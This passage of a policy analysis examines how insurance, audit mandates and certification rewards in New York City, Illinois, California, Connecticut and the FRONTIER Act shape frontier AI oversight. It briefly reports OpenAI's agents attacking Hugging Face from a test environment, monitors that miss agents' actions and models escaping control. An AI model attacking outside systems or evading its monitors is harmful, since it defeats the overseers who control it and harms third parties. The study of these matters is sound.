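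Governments could also cover the losses that private insurers can't. CSIS proposes a layered federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would then face less risk of bankruptcy and might raise their coverage limits enough to make thorough inspection worthwhile. But developers might do less to prevent the worst accidents, since taxpayers would cover the losses. The government would therefore need to charge developers for the backstop, and charge careless ones more.

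Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory public insurance programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used. If computing power alone set the fee, a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by passing an audit. The US oil spill fund has a similar weakness, because oil companies pay a fixed tax on each barrel however careful they are. A discount for audited models would solve this, as long as the developer couldn't pick a lenient auditor.

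AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests bringing in investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose money if a defined disaster occurs. Investors can supply far more capital than insurers alone. But most investors can't judge an AI model themselves, and if the developer chose and paid the bond's rater, it could shop for a good rating, as bond issuers did before 2008.

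In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, so that each has a reason to watch the others. Since 1975, Congress has similarly required all American reactor owners to contribute if any one of them has a major accident. Yet the owners set up no effective body to inspect one another until after Three Mile Island. Their contributions were due only after an accident, so another owner's carelessness cost them nothing until then. AI companies would probably watch each other more closely if they had to pay in advance, and if they all paid more whenever an inspector found one of them careless.

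## Audits required by law in New York City, Illinois and a federal bill

A law can require audits even of companies that don't want them, whereas an insurer can inspect only those that want its cover. But companies that don't want an audit then have a reason to argue that the law does not apply to them. Many employers in New York City seem to have done this under one of the first laws to require audits of automated systems. Illinois has since passed an audit law for the largest AI developers, and a bill in Congress would go further.

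### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose it selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. The "impact ratio" for women is then

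30 ÷ 40 = 0.75

Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might sue under other laws.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interpreted this narrowly. Under its rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer can decide that it needs no audit because a recruiter reads the score alongside each CV, and nobody outside the company can see whether the recruiter ever looks past the 20 highest scores.

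For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for compliance with the law. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit, but an outsider can't tell how many broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that its software doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance".

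The New York State Comptroller then reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and most of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

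Employers also had a good reason to stay silent. A bad impact ratio gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Later violations cost up to $1,500 each, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so the total could grow large if the city enforced the law strictly. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who worked under the law and found that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Even auditors who had clients struggled to get data from them.

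An audit law for AI developers should therefore depend on facts that a regulator can check, such as a company's revenue, and as little as possible on how the company describes its own conduct. Publishing a list of the companies that must comply also helps, because it makes missing reports visible.

### Audit clauses that California and New York dropped

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public false confidence about smaller ones. California passed a milder law, SB 53, the following year. An early version included an audit requirement, but the final law did not.

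New York's RAISE Act similarly began with a requirement for an annual audit, which legislators removed before passing the bill in June 2025. Both states' laws still require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but readers of these documents have to trust the company's account of what it did.

Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a notable difference from the California and New York laws, on which Illinois legislators otherwise modelled much of the bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws together set a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country. If so, audits are part of that standard only because of the Illinois law.

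### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin in January 2028.

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A regulator can check both facts much more easily than it can check how a recruiter uses a score. However, a company could train a very dangerous model before its revenue reaches that level, and it would not have to be audited.

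The company must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out certain crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or escape human control. Ordinary fraud and discrimination by AI fall outside the definition, even if their victims together lose more than $1 billion.

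Each year, the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own plan. In the report, the auditor must describe and explain any material departures, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the plan have enough power to carry it out.

The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether it is safe. The company chooses its own danger thresholds, though its plan must explain how it sets them. A company with a lax plan could follow it perfectly and receive an excellent report. The audit could still catch a company that skipped its own tests before a release or never assigned anyone to read the results. These failures are probably more common than deliberate deception.

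The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules are weaker than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules for accountants. SB 315 doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also run a joint business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic. The state doesn't license auditors either. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia is studying how to license them and that California has created a registry.

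Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The law doesn't expressly give auditors a right to interview staff. It protects safety employees who tell the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a danger. Auditors aren't on that list, so an engineer who wants to tell the auditor about a disabled monitor might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

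Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The state attorney general, who enforces the law, can also request the report, but the developer may redact that copy on the same grounds. A developer could therefore hide a bad finding from the attorney general by calling it a trade secret.

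### What it would cost to refuse

A developer without an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The invented developer from the first section would lose $22 million by commissioning an audit, so a penalty changes its decision only if the expected cost exceeds 22. Even if the state were certain to impose the maximum, the developer would save

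22 − 1 = 21

by refusing the first audit and 22 − 3 = 19 by refusing a later one. If the state imposed the penalty only half the time, the expected cost of a later refusal would be 1.5. The Illinois penalty is nowhere near enough.

But most of that 22 came from a three-week delay, and the Illinois audit doesn't delay a release. The developer gains 8 overall, as it does with an embedded evaluator who causes no delay, so it doesn't need to be threatened into commissioning the audit.

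With a stricter auditor, who has a 30% chance of a bad finding, the developer would lose 2. A first penalty of 1 would be too small to outweigh that loss. A later penalty of 3 would be enough if the developer thought the state was more than two-thirds likely to impose it. The penalty could therefore make a developer accept a cheap annual audit, but not a long delay.

The smallest company that must get an audit earns $1 million in about 17 hours. Most such companies will probably comply anyway, because openly refusing would embarrass them and give customers and investors reason to worry. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have registered with it, so a journalist can check which of them have posted no report. New York City's law doesn't provide for such a list. The penalty matters more when a company gets a poor audit, because that is harder to notice than a missing report.

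### The federal FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft of a general AI law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it combined audits every six months with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. They later split the draft into separate bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, contains the rules for the most capable models. It places developers in three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

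| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish a safety plan; register; have an annual compliance audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
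| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The annual compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, though the auditor would also have a right of access to the company's staff and systems. The main addition is that top-tier companies would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a kind of licensed private body that California lawmakers had already considered. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety plan is good enough, as well as whether the company follows it.

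A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its tests and methods for approval. Developers would still choose among licensed IVOs, so they could pick a lenient one.

The bill tries to limit this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the bill would also make them immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Immunity would help small organisations enter the field, but it would leave a careless IVO with little to lose except its licence, and a government that had licensed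 only two or three IVOs might hesitate to revoke one's licence.

An IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not persuade the IVO to soften the report before the government saw it, though it could still argue with the IVO during the assessment. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether it considered the response adequate, and the developer would have to pass that opinion to the Under Secretary. The government could also order an extra assessment to check the IVO's findings. This resembles Gujarat's repeat measurements, although the government would decide when to use it.

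An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to prison.

The bill defines the standard that IVOs apply in a surprising way. A developer has done enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that a model promises $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is

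0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

so the model passes. Few people would accept those odds from a nuclear plant. The test also treats a benefit to the developer's customers as making up for a danger to people who never use the model. An IVO could inspect a company thoroughly and still have to approve it under this definition, so a stricter definition might do more for safety than stricter rules on who can be an IVO.

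For most violations, the federal penalty would be up to $1 million a day. If the courts imposed the maximum in the worked example, the total penalty after 23 days would exceed the developer's loss of $22 million. The bill would therefore deter refusal far better than the Illinois law, even where an audit was expensive.

### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Unlike the freeze in the June draft, this clause has no expiry date.

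Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor from Indiana, says a single standard would avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Unions and some safety groups object. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it "a generational mistake" to restrict states while Congress has done so little, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

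The timing supports Carson's side. If the bill became law in the middle of 2027, it could cancel the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place. The first federal compliance audit would not be due until the middle of 2028, and the IVO duty would start a year after the government licensed the first IVO able to take a client. If licensing went slowly, the states would have lost their power to require audits long before the strictest federal check began.

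Illinois will let a developer meet its law by complying with a federal law that requires equivalent audits and incident reports. This partly addresses the reasonable concern that developers will face differing state laws. Other states could copy the clause, which could let a company satisfy all of them with one good audit.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's prospects

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for an outside assessment but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time the company had backed a federal audit mandate. Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, announced the position at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. The position may be sincere, and it also makes business sense, since a company that already pays for outside assessments would like its rivals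 to pay for them too.

The bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee take up the bill in September. By mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

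Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. Trahan began to rewrite the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report on the new version, which would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a stricter state could keep its own audit. The new version would also require more incident reports, and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

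As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. They would have more votes in the new Congress, but President Donald Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and prefers "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Trahan's changes probably make those Republican votes harder to win, because a single national rule was the main thing the bill offered Republicans.

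### An annual audit or a release gate

Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both require a developer to publish a risk report by the day it releases a model, but neither requires an auditor's approval before release. In Illinois, a large developer must state how much outside evaluators were involved, and it may lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

The great advantage of a release gate is that the model is checked before it can harm the public. Under an annual audit, a developer could release a faulty model the day after the auditor leaves, and nobody would have to examine it for a year, by which time the company may have replaced it.

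The cost of a gate rises with the number of releases. Suppose the invented developer releases four models a year, and each gated audit takes three weeks. It pays

4 × (2 + 30 + 5) = 148

a year, compared with 2 + 5 = 7 for a single annual audit that delays nothing. If each gated audit brings 15 in trust and sales and prevents 100 in harm to strangers, the gate is worth

(4 × 15) + (4 × 100) − 148 = 312

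to society. An annual audit that does the same for only one of the four models is worth 15 + 100 − 7 = 108. On these figures the gate is much better, even though the developer would hate it.

This assumes that an auditor does equally good work in both cases, which is doubtful. When a release is waiting, each extra week of testing costs the developer 10, or five times the auditor's whole fee. Engineers will rush to answer questions, managers will ring the auditor every day, and an auditor who finds something odd on the last afternoon will be tempted to let it go. If haste halves the harm that each gated audit prevents, the gate is worth

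60 + 200 − 148 = 112

and its advantage nearly disappears. An annual audit may also do more than the example allows. If the auditor finds that the company habitually ignores its own test results, the repair makes every later release safer.

A release gate also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside OpenAI's own test environment, so a check at public release would not have stopped them. A thief can also steal a model long before its release. A strict gate might even encourage a developer to keep its most capable model internal for longer, where it could help build the next one without any outside review. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act handle this better because both cover risks from internal use and call for regular summaries of them, normally every three months.

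A government could require audits earlier, before staff first use a model. But developers try out many versions during training, and stopping for an auditor each time would halt research. The government would have to choose the few versions that mattered, and the developer would know far more about which ones those were.

Periodic checks have a similar weakness when progress is fast. An audit of a company's spring models is evidence about its autumn models only if the two are fairly similar or the company's safeguards have a wide safety margin. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring an IVO to send a new report within seven days of deciding that its earlier approval no longer holds. An IVO can reach that decision only if it is still monitoring, so the duty to provide continuing assessment may matter more than the six-month deadline.

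A sensible law could require regular audits of the whole company, plus a short check before release only for a model much more capable than any the auditor has seen. If the auditor had already worked alongside the developer during training, this check might take half a week. The developer in the first section was better off with a check of that length.

### Minimum compliance and the cost of mandates

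A company that must have an audit may cooperate only as far as the law demands, and its engineers may tell the auditor only what their lawyers approve. This would be a serious loss at the most open companies, such as Anthropic, which now gives METR access much like an employee's, though no American law would require it. But a mandate matters most for companies that would otherwise have no audit, and for them even a minimal one is an improvement. Lawmakers could also leave room for companies to do more than the law requires, and publish which ones did. SB 315 does a little of this by encouraging developers to disclose more than they must.

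Most employers using hiring software in New York City seem to have performed no audits, because the law let them decide that it didn't apply to them. Legislators who worry that companies will do only the minimum should first make sure that companies cannot opt out, and only then try to make the audits more ambitious.

Cost is a weaker objection. Even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest company that must have one in Illinois about 0.2% of its revenue. A larger danger is that established companies will help write rules that only they can easily meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned of such "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The revenue thresholds in both measures protect small companies for now. A company about to cross one will have to pay for lawyers and new record-keeping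 as well as an auditor, and it will have fewer customers than OpenAI to spread the expense over.

Opponents also fear that mandates will slow American developers while foreign ones continue. This is a good argument against requiring long reviews before release, but it applies poorly to annual audits, which take staff time but don't delay products. Some people would welcome a slower pace, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for one in September. A government that wants to slow the industry should still do so openly, because auditors who know their real job is to cause delay will have little reason to be efficient.

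The most difficult objection is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build tests that measure what assessors want them to, and how little agreement there is on which risks matter most. A law passed now could keep poor methods in use for years. Illinois mostly avoids this problem by having auditors check whether a company keeps its promises, which they can do without a perfect test for danger. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs judge whether the promises are good enough, which is harder. It would let IVOs propose their own methods and require the government to revoke the licence of any IVO whose methods become obsolete, but the Commerce Department would need staff who could recognise when that had happened.

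### When voluntary testing becomes a performance

The opposite worry is that without a mandate, developers will commission testing for show. A developer could give a respected group a narrow question and a few days, then announce that outsiders have tested the model. Even if everything the developer says is true, customers could conclude that the model is safe and legislators that they don't need to act.

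METR and Redwood Research found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system. Defenders of voluntary testing can cite this result, since a company that only wanted to appear careful would probably not have let them examine that system. But the exercise covered only one system, and OpenAI could have refused it. The public also can't count the tests that developers declined, so the known successes may make voluntary testing look more effective than it is.

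Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and previously led responsible-AI strategy at Meta. She asks what happens after an evaluator finds a problem, and argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

Requiring an audit by law does not ensure that the audit is accurate or that the developer fixes the problems it finds. Gujarat's pollution audits were compulsory before the experiment, and many plants paid for a good report. In Illinois, auditors will recommend improvements that the developer can ignore unless it has broken the law or its own plan. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to answer each recommendation in writing, but not to carry it out. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory, and limits the power to stop a model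 to cases of imminent catastrophe.

Most of what auditors find will call for more than a recommendation but less than an emergency shutdown. Suppose an IVO reports that a company's monitor misses a tenth of its agents' actions. No disaster is imminent, so the Secretary can't suspend the model, and the company replies that it will consider an upgrade next year. A deadline for fixing each serious fault, and a daily fine for missing it, would give the company a reason to fix the monitor sooner. The IVO could then check the repair.

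## Certification as a reward in California and Connecticut

A government can reward developers that accept an audit instead of punishing those that refuse. American states have mostly considered offering protection in court. A developer would pay a state-approved private body to check its model, and anyone who later sued over harm from that model would find it harder to win.

### Regulatory markets

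These schemes grew out of "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In a regulatory market, the government decides what result it wants and licenses several private regulators. Each regulator chooses how to achieve that result, and every developer must buy oversight from one of them.

Suppose the government decides that models must almost never help a user make a nerve agent. One private regulator might make developers remove certain chemistry from the training data, while another might make them monitor users' requests. The government would test models under both regulators and withdraw the licence of a regulator if the models it oversaw kept failing. Developers would tend to pick the regulator whose rules met the target at the lowest cost. According to AI Frontiers, supporters argue that legislators understand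 these models less well than the companies building them, and that detailed rules soon go out of date.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a version called "private governance", and a non-profit named Fathom turned it into model legislation. Ball now works at OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

In Hadfield's version, developers must buy oversight. The California bill that Fathom backed made this optional and offered legal protection to developers that did so. This weakens a verifier's position, because a developer that finds every verifier too strict can go without one.

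### How California's legal shield shrank

In its original 2025 form, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered immunity. The bill changed several times before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

| Version | Who would approve the verifiers | What a developer would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The state attorney general | Immunity from civil claims over harm from a certified model |
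| May 2025 | The state attorney general | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which the victim could rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No presumption |
| September 2026, as signed | The Government Operations Agency | A court may consider the audit, but the audit does not decide the case |

Under the first version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a victim could have lost a lawsuit even with proof that the developer was careless. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

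By May, the shield had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A victim could still win by showing that the developer had been careless. Anyone who sues for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have helped developers less than it seemed to.

The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators had removed the presumption by January 2026. Under a later draft, the commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and a stricter "advanced safety standard", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*. The final law creates no commission and doesn't require two levels of standard. Instead, the Government Operations Agency must draw on existing standards and consult working groups, which will include safety experts and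 engineers from competing AI companies.

AI Frontiers says that SB 813 failed. The shield did fail, but the bill became law.

### What an audit is now worth in a California court

The law applies to lawsuits claiming that someone's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. In such a case, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour, but says the exact meaning is unclear.

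The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever the auditor concluded. A developer could use the clause to show that it had been careful, but a victim could also use it to bring in an audit that had warned the developer about the fault that later caused the harm. SB 813 doesn't make audit reports confidential, so the developer can't count on hiding a bad one. This makes the clause most useful to a developer that fixes the faults its auditor finds, which seems like the right result.

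The clause may not add much, though. Courts often let a company sued for negligence show that it followed industry practice, and an outside audit is similar evidence. The clause could matter more in a strict liability case, where a judge might otherwise rule that the company's care was irrelevant.

No developer can use the clause until California has identified the standards. SB 813 doesn't require audits, and failing to meet one of its standards doesn't by itself make a company liable. The agency must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any model.

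### How much protection would pay for an audit

The invented developer from the first section loses 22 (in millions of dollars) by commissioning an audit before release. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a claim for 300 that the audit would not prevent. The developer's expected liability is

0.10 × 300 = 30

The audit is worthwhile only if legal protection removes more than 22 of this 30, or about 73%. The table shows the outcome at different levels of protection.

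| Share of liability removed | Developer's result if it commissions the audit | Expected compensation left for victims |
|---|---|---|
| None | −22 | 30 |
| Half | −7 | 15 |
| 80% | +2 | 6 |
| All | +8 | 0 |

Halving liability would not persuade this developer to have an audit, but it would cut the compensation that victims of any audited developer can expect from 30 to 15. An 80% shield would persuade this developer, but victims could then expect only 6.

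The public could still benefit overall. In the example, the audit prevents an expected 100 in harm to strangers, far more than the 24 that victims lose in compensation. However, the people who lose compensation are not the people whom the audit saves from harm. A shield also makes the public worse off overall if the audit is poor. If this audit prevented only 10 in harm, strangers would still lose 24 in compensation.

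California's final clause offers much less than 73%. If evidence of an audit lowers the developer's expected liability by a tenth, the developer saves 3, which is far too little to offset a loss of 22. But an audit that causes no delay, by a strict auditor with a 30% chance of a bad finding, leaves the developer only 2 worse off, so a saving of 3 would make the audit worthwhile. The clause might therefore encourage annual audits of the kind Illinois will require, but not long testing before a release.

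A state's promise also covers only cases that its law governs. A court applying Florida law to Florida's suit against OpenAI would not have to follow California's rule. California has about 12% of the American population. If claims were spread evenly across the country, complete immunity under California law would save the developer

0.12 × 30 = 3.6

The actual share could be higher because many developers are based there and people may sue them where they are based. Even so, one state would struggle to offer enough legal protection to justify the cost of an expensive audit. A federal shield wouldn't have this limit, but it would take compensation from victims in every state.

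### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut passed a broad AI law in spring 2026 that includes a multiyear pilot. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certification would help a company in court but would not shield it completely.

In Connecticut, a developer gets the legal benefit by earning a certificate, whereas in California it only needs to have had an audit. A certificate is easier for a jury to understand, and a developer has to satisfy the verifier to get it. But requiring one also makes a strict verifier riskier for the developer, because a developer that fails loses the legal benefit.

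About 1% of Americans live in Connecticut. On the same assumption about where people sue, even complete immunity there would save the developer only 0.3. The pilot is therefore unlikely to change what a large developer does before release. It may appeal more to a small local company, such as one that adapts someone else's model to screen tenants, because most claims against it would arise in the state.

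A small pilot can still provide useful evidence. Connecticut could have two IVOs assess the same product without telling either about the other, and compare their conclusions. It could also count how often each IVO refuses a certificate. It will probably take longer to learn what a certificate is worth in court, because someone must first suffer harm, sue and get a ruling.

Virginia has not offered developers any legal benefit. HB 797, passed in 2026, directs a state commission on technology and science to recommend how to license independent verification organizations. The Transparency Coalition, which advises legislators on these laws, thinks a bill could follow in early 2027. Virginia may be wise to wait, since it can adopt whatever works elsewhere.

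### California's registry of auditors

Newsom signed a second law, AB 1405, on the same day as SB 813. From January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or perform a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state. A covered audit checks the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The requirement would probably apply to an auditor who checks whether a developer follows the safety plan that California requires, but not to a researcher who only tests whether a model can write computer viruses.

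To register, an auditor must state the laws it audits under and its services, qualifications and procedures. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public website where people can look up auditors and report misconduct. The state can investigate an auditor, remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Auditors also may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, worked at the developer and was responsible for what is being audited.

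The rule on auditors taking jobs with the developer is weaker. An early draft barred an auditor from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to join the developer could apply the week after signing the report, and might write a more favorable report with that in mind.

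The report must cover the audit's aims, scope and limits, the results with supporting documents, how to fix any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. According to Mondaq, the auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit complied with the law, and keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years. Keeping records this long helps because lawsuits can arrive years after a release, and a court could then check whether the auditor examined the version that caused the harm.

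AB 1405 treats licensed accountants in good standing as already meeting some of these requirements, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This spares accountants two overlapping sets of rules. But the accountants' rules were written for company accounts, and a good accountant may know very little about testing a model.

Registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent. The registry consists mostly of what auditors report about themselves. Auditors must also display their registration number in every advertisement, and customers could mistake it for state approval. SB 813 addresses competence separately by letting auditors apply for designation as IVOs. Applicants must describe their qualifications, tests and methods, and the state will consider whether they have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess.

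The software industry group BSA objected to SB 813 in August, before it passed. It argued that the science was too immature, that the state might favour particular methods too early, and that people might come to expect a state-designated IVO even where another check made more sense. The last concern is serious, because an insurer or court could treat a voluntary standard as the normal one. But the state has to review its criteria regularly. Waiting for settled methods also has a drawback, because Illinois developers will need auditors in 2028, and groups that have already described their methods to California will be easier to judge.

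SB 813 also directs the agency to accept equivalent audits where practicable. If California accepted the Illinois audit, a developer could get the benefit in a California court for little extra money. California would then gain few additional audits, although it might improve the ones developers already have to buy.

### The move from reward to requirement

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the state to carry them out sooner. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for publishing IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the work on the auditor registry from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

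The order also called for advice by 16 November on whether to change California's AI safety laws. The four possible changes it listed were placing IVOs inside the labs of all large frontier developers, having IVOs verify the safety documents that developers file, requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models, and making companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

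Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on the resulting report, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This proposal is much closer to Hadfield's original idea than SB 813 is, because the government would set the goals and developers couldn't decline the oversight.

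The experts also want the state to license IVOs and to consider assigning evaluations itself, so that developers no longer choose their evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Evaluators have also told Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they have to be careful if they want developers to let them back in.

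Another recommendation would put a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors and use the money for CalCompute, a public computing service. While audits remain voluntary, the surcharge would discourage developers from commissioning them, which is contrary to California's aim. The effect would be small, since a 10% surcharge would add 0.2 to the example's cost of 37. If the state required audits, developers could not avoid the surcharge by refusing an audit.

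None of these recommendations is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will have to decide whether to support them. If California adopts mandatory testing, the clause about audits in court will be a weaker incentive, though it could still affect how courts treat a developer that exceeded the minimum.

### Whether competing verifiers would lower their standards

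Verifiers that compete for customers have a reason to find faster and cheaper tests, but they can also attract customers by passing nearly everyone. Bond issuers shopped for ratings in this way before 2008. A strong legal reward adds to the danger. In the example, a bad finding costs the developer 50. If failing also meant losing a shield worth 24, it would cost 74. A lenient verifier who cut the chance of a bad finding from 10% to 2% would then save the developer

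0.08 × 74 ≈ 6

instead of the 4 it would save without a shield. California's clause adds less of this pressure, because it doesn't depend on passing. So the weaker reward has at least one advantage.

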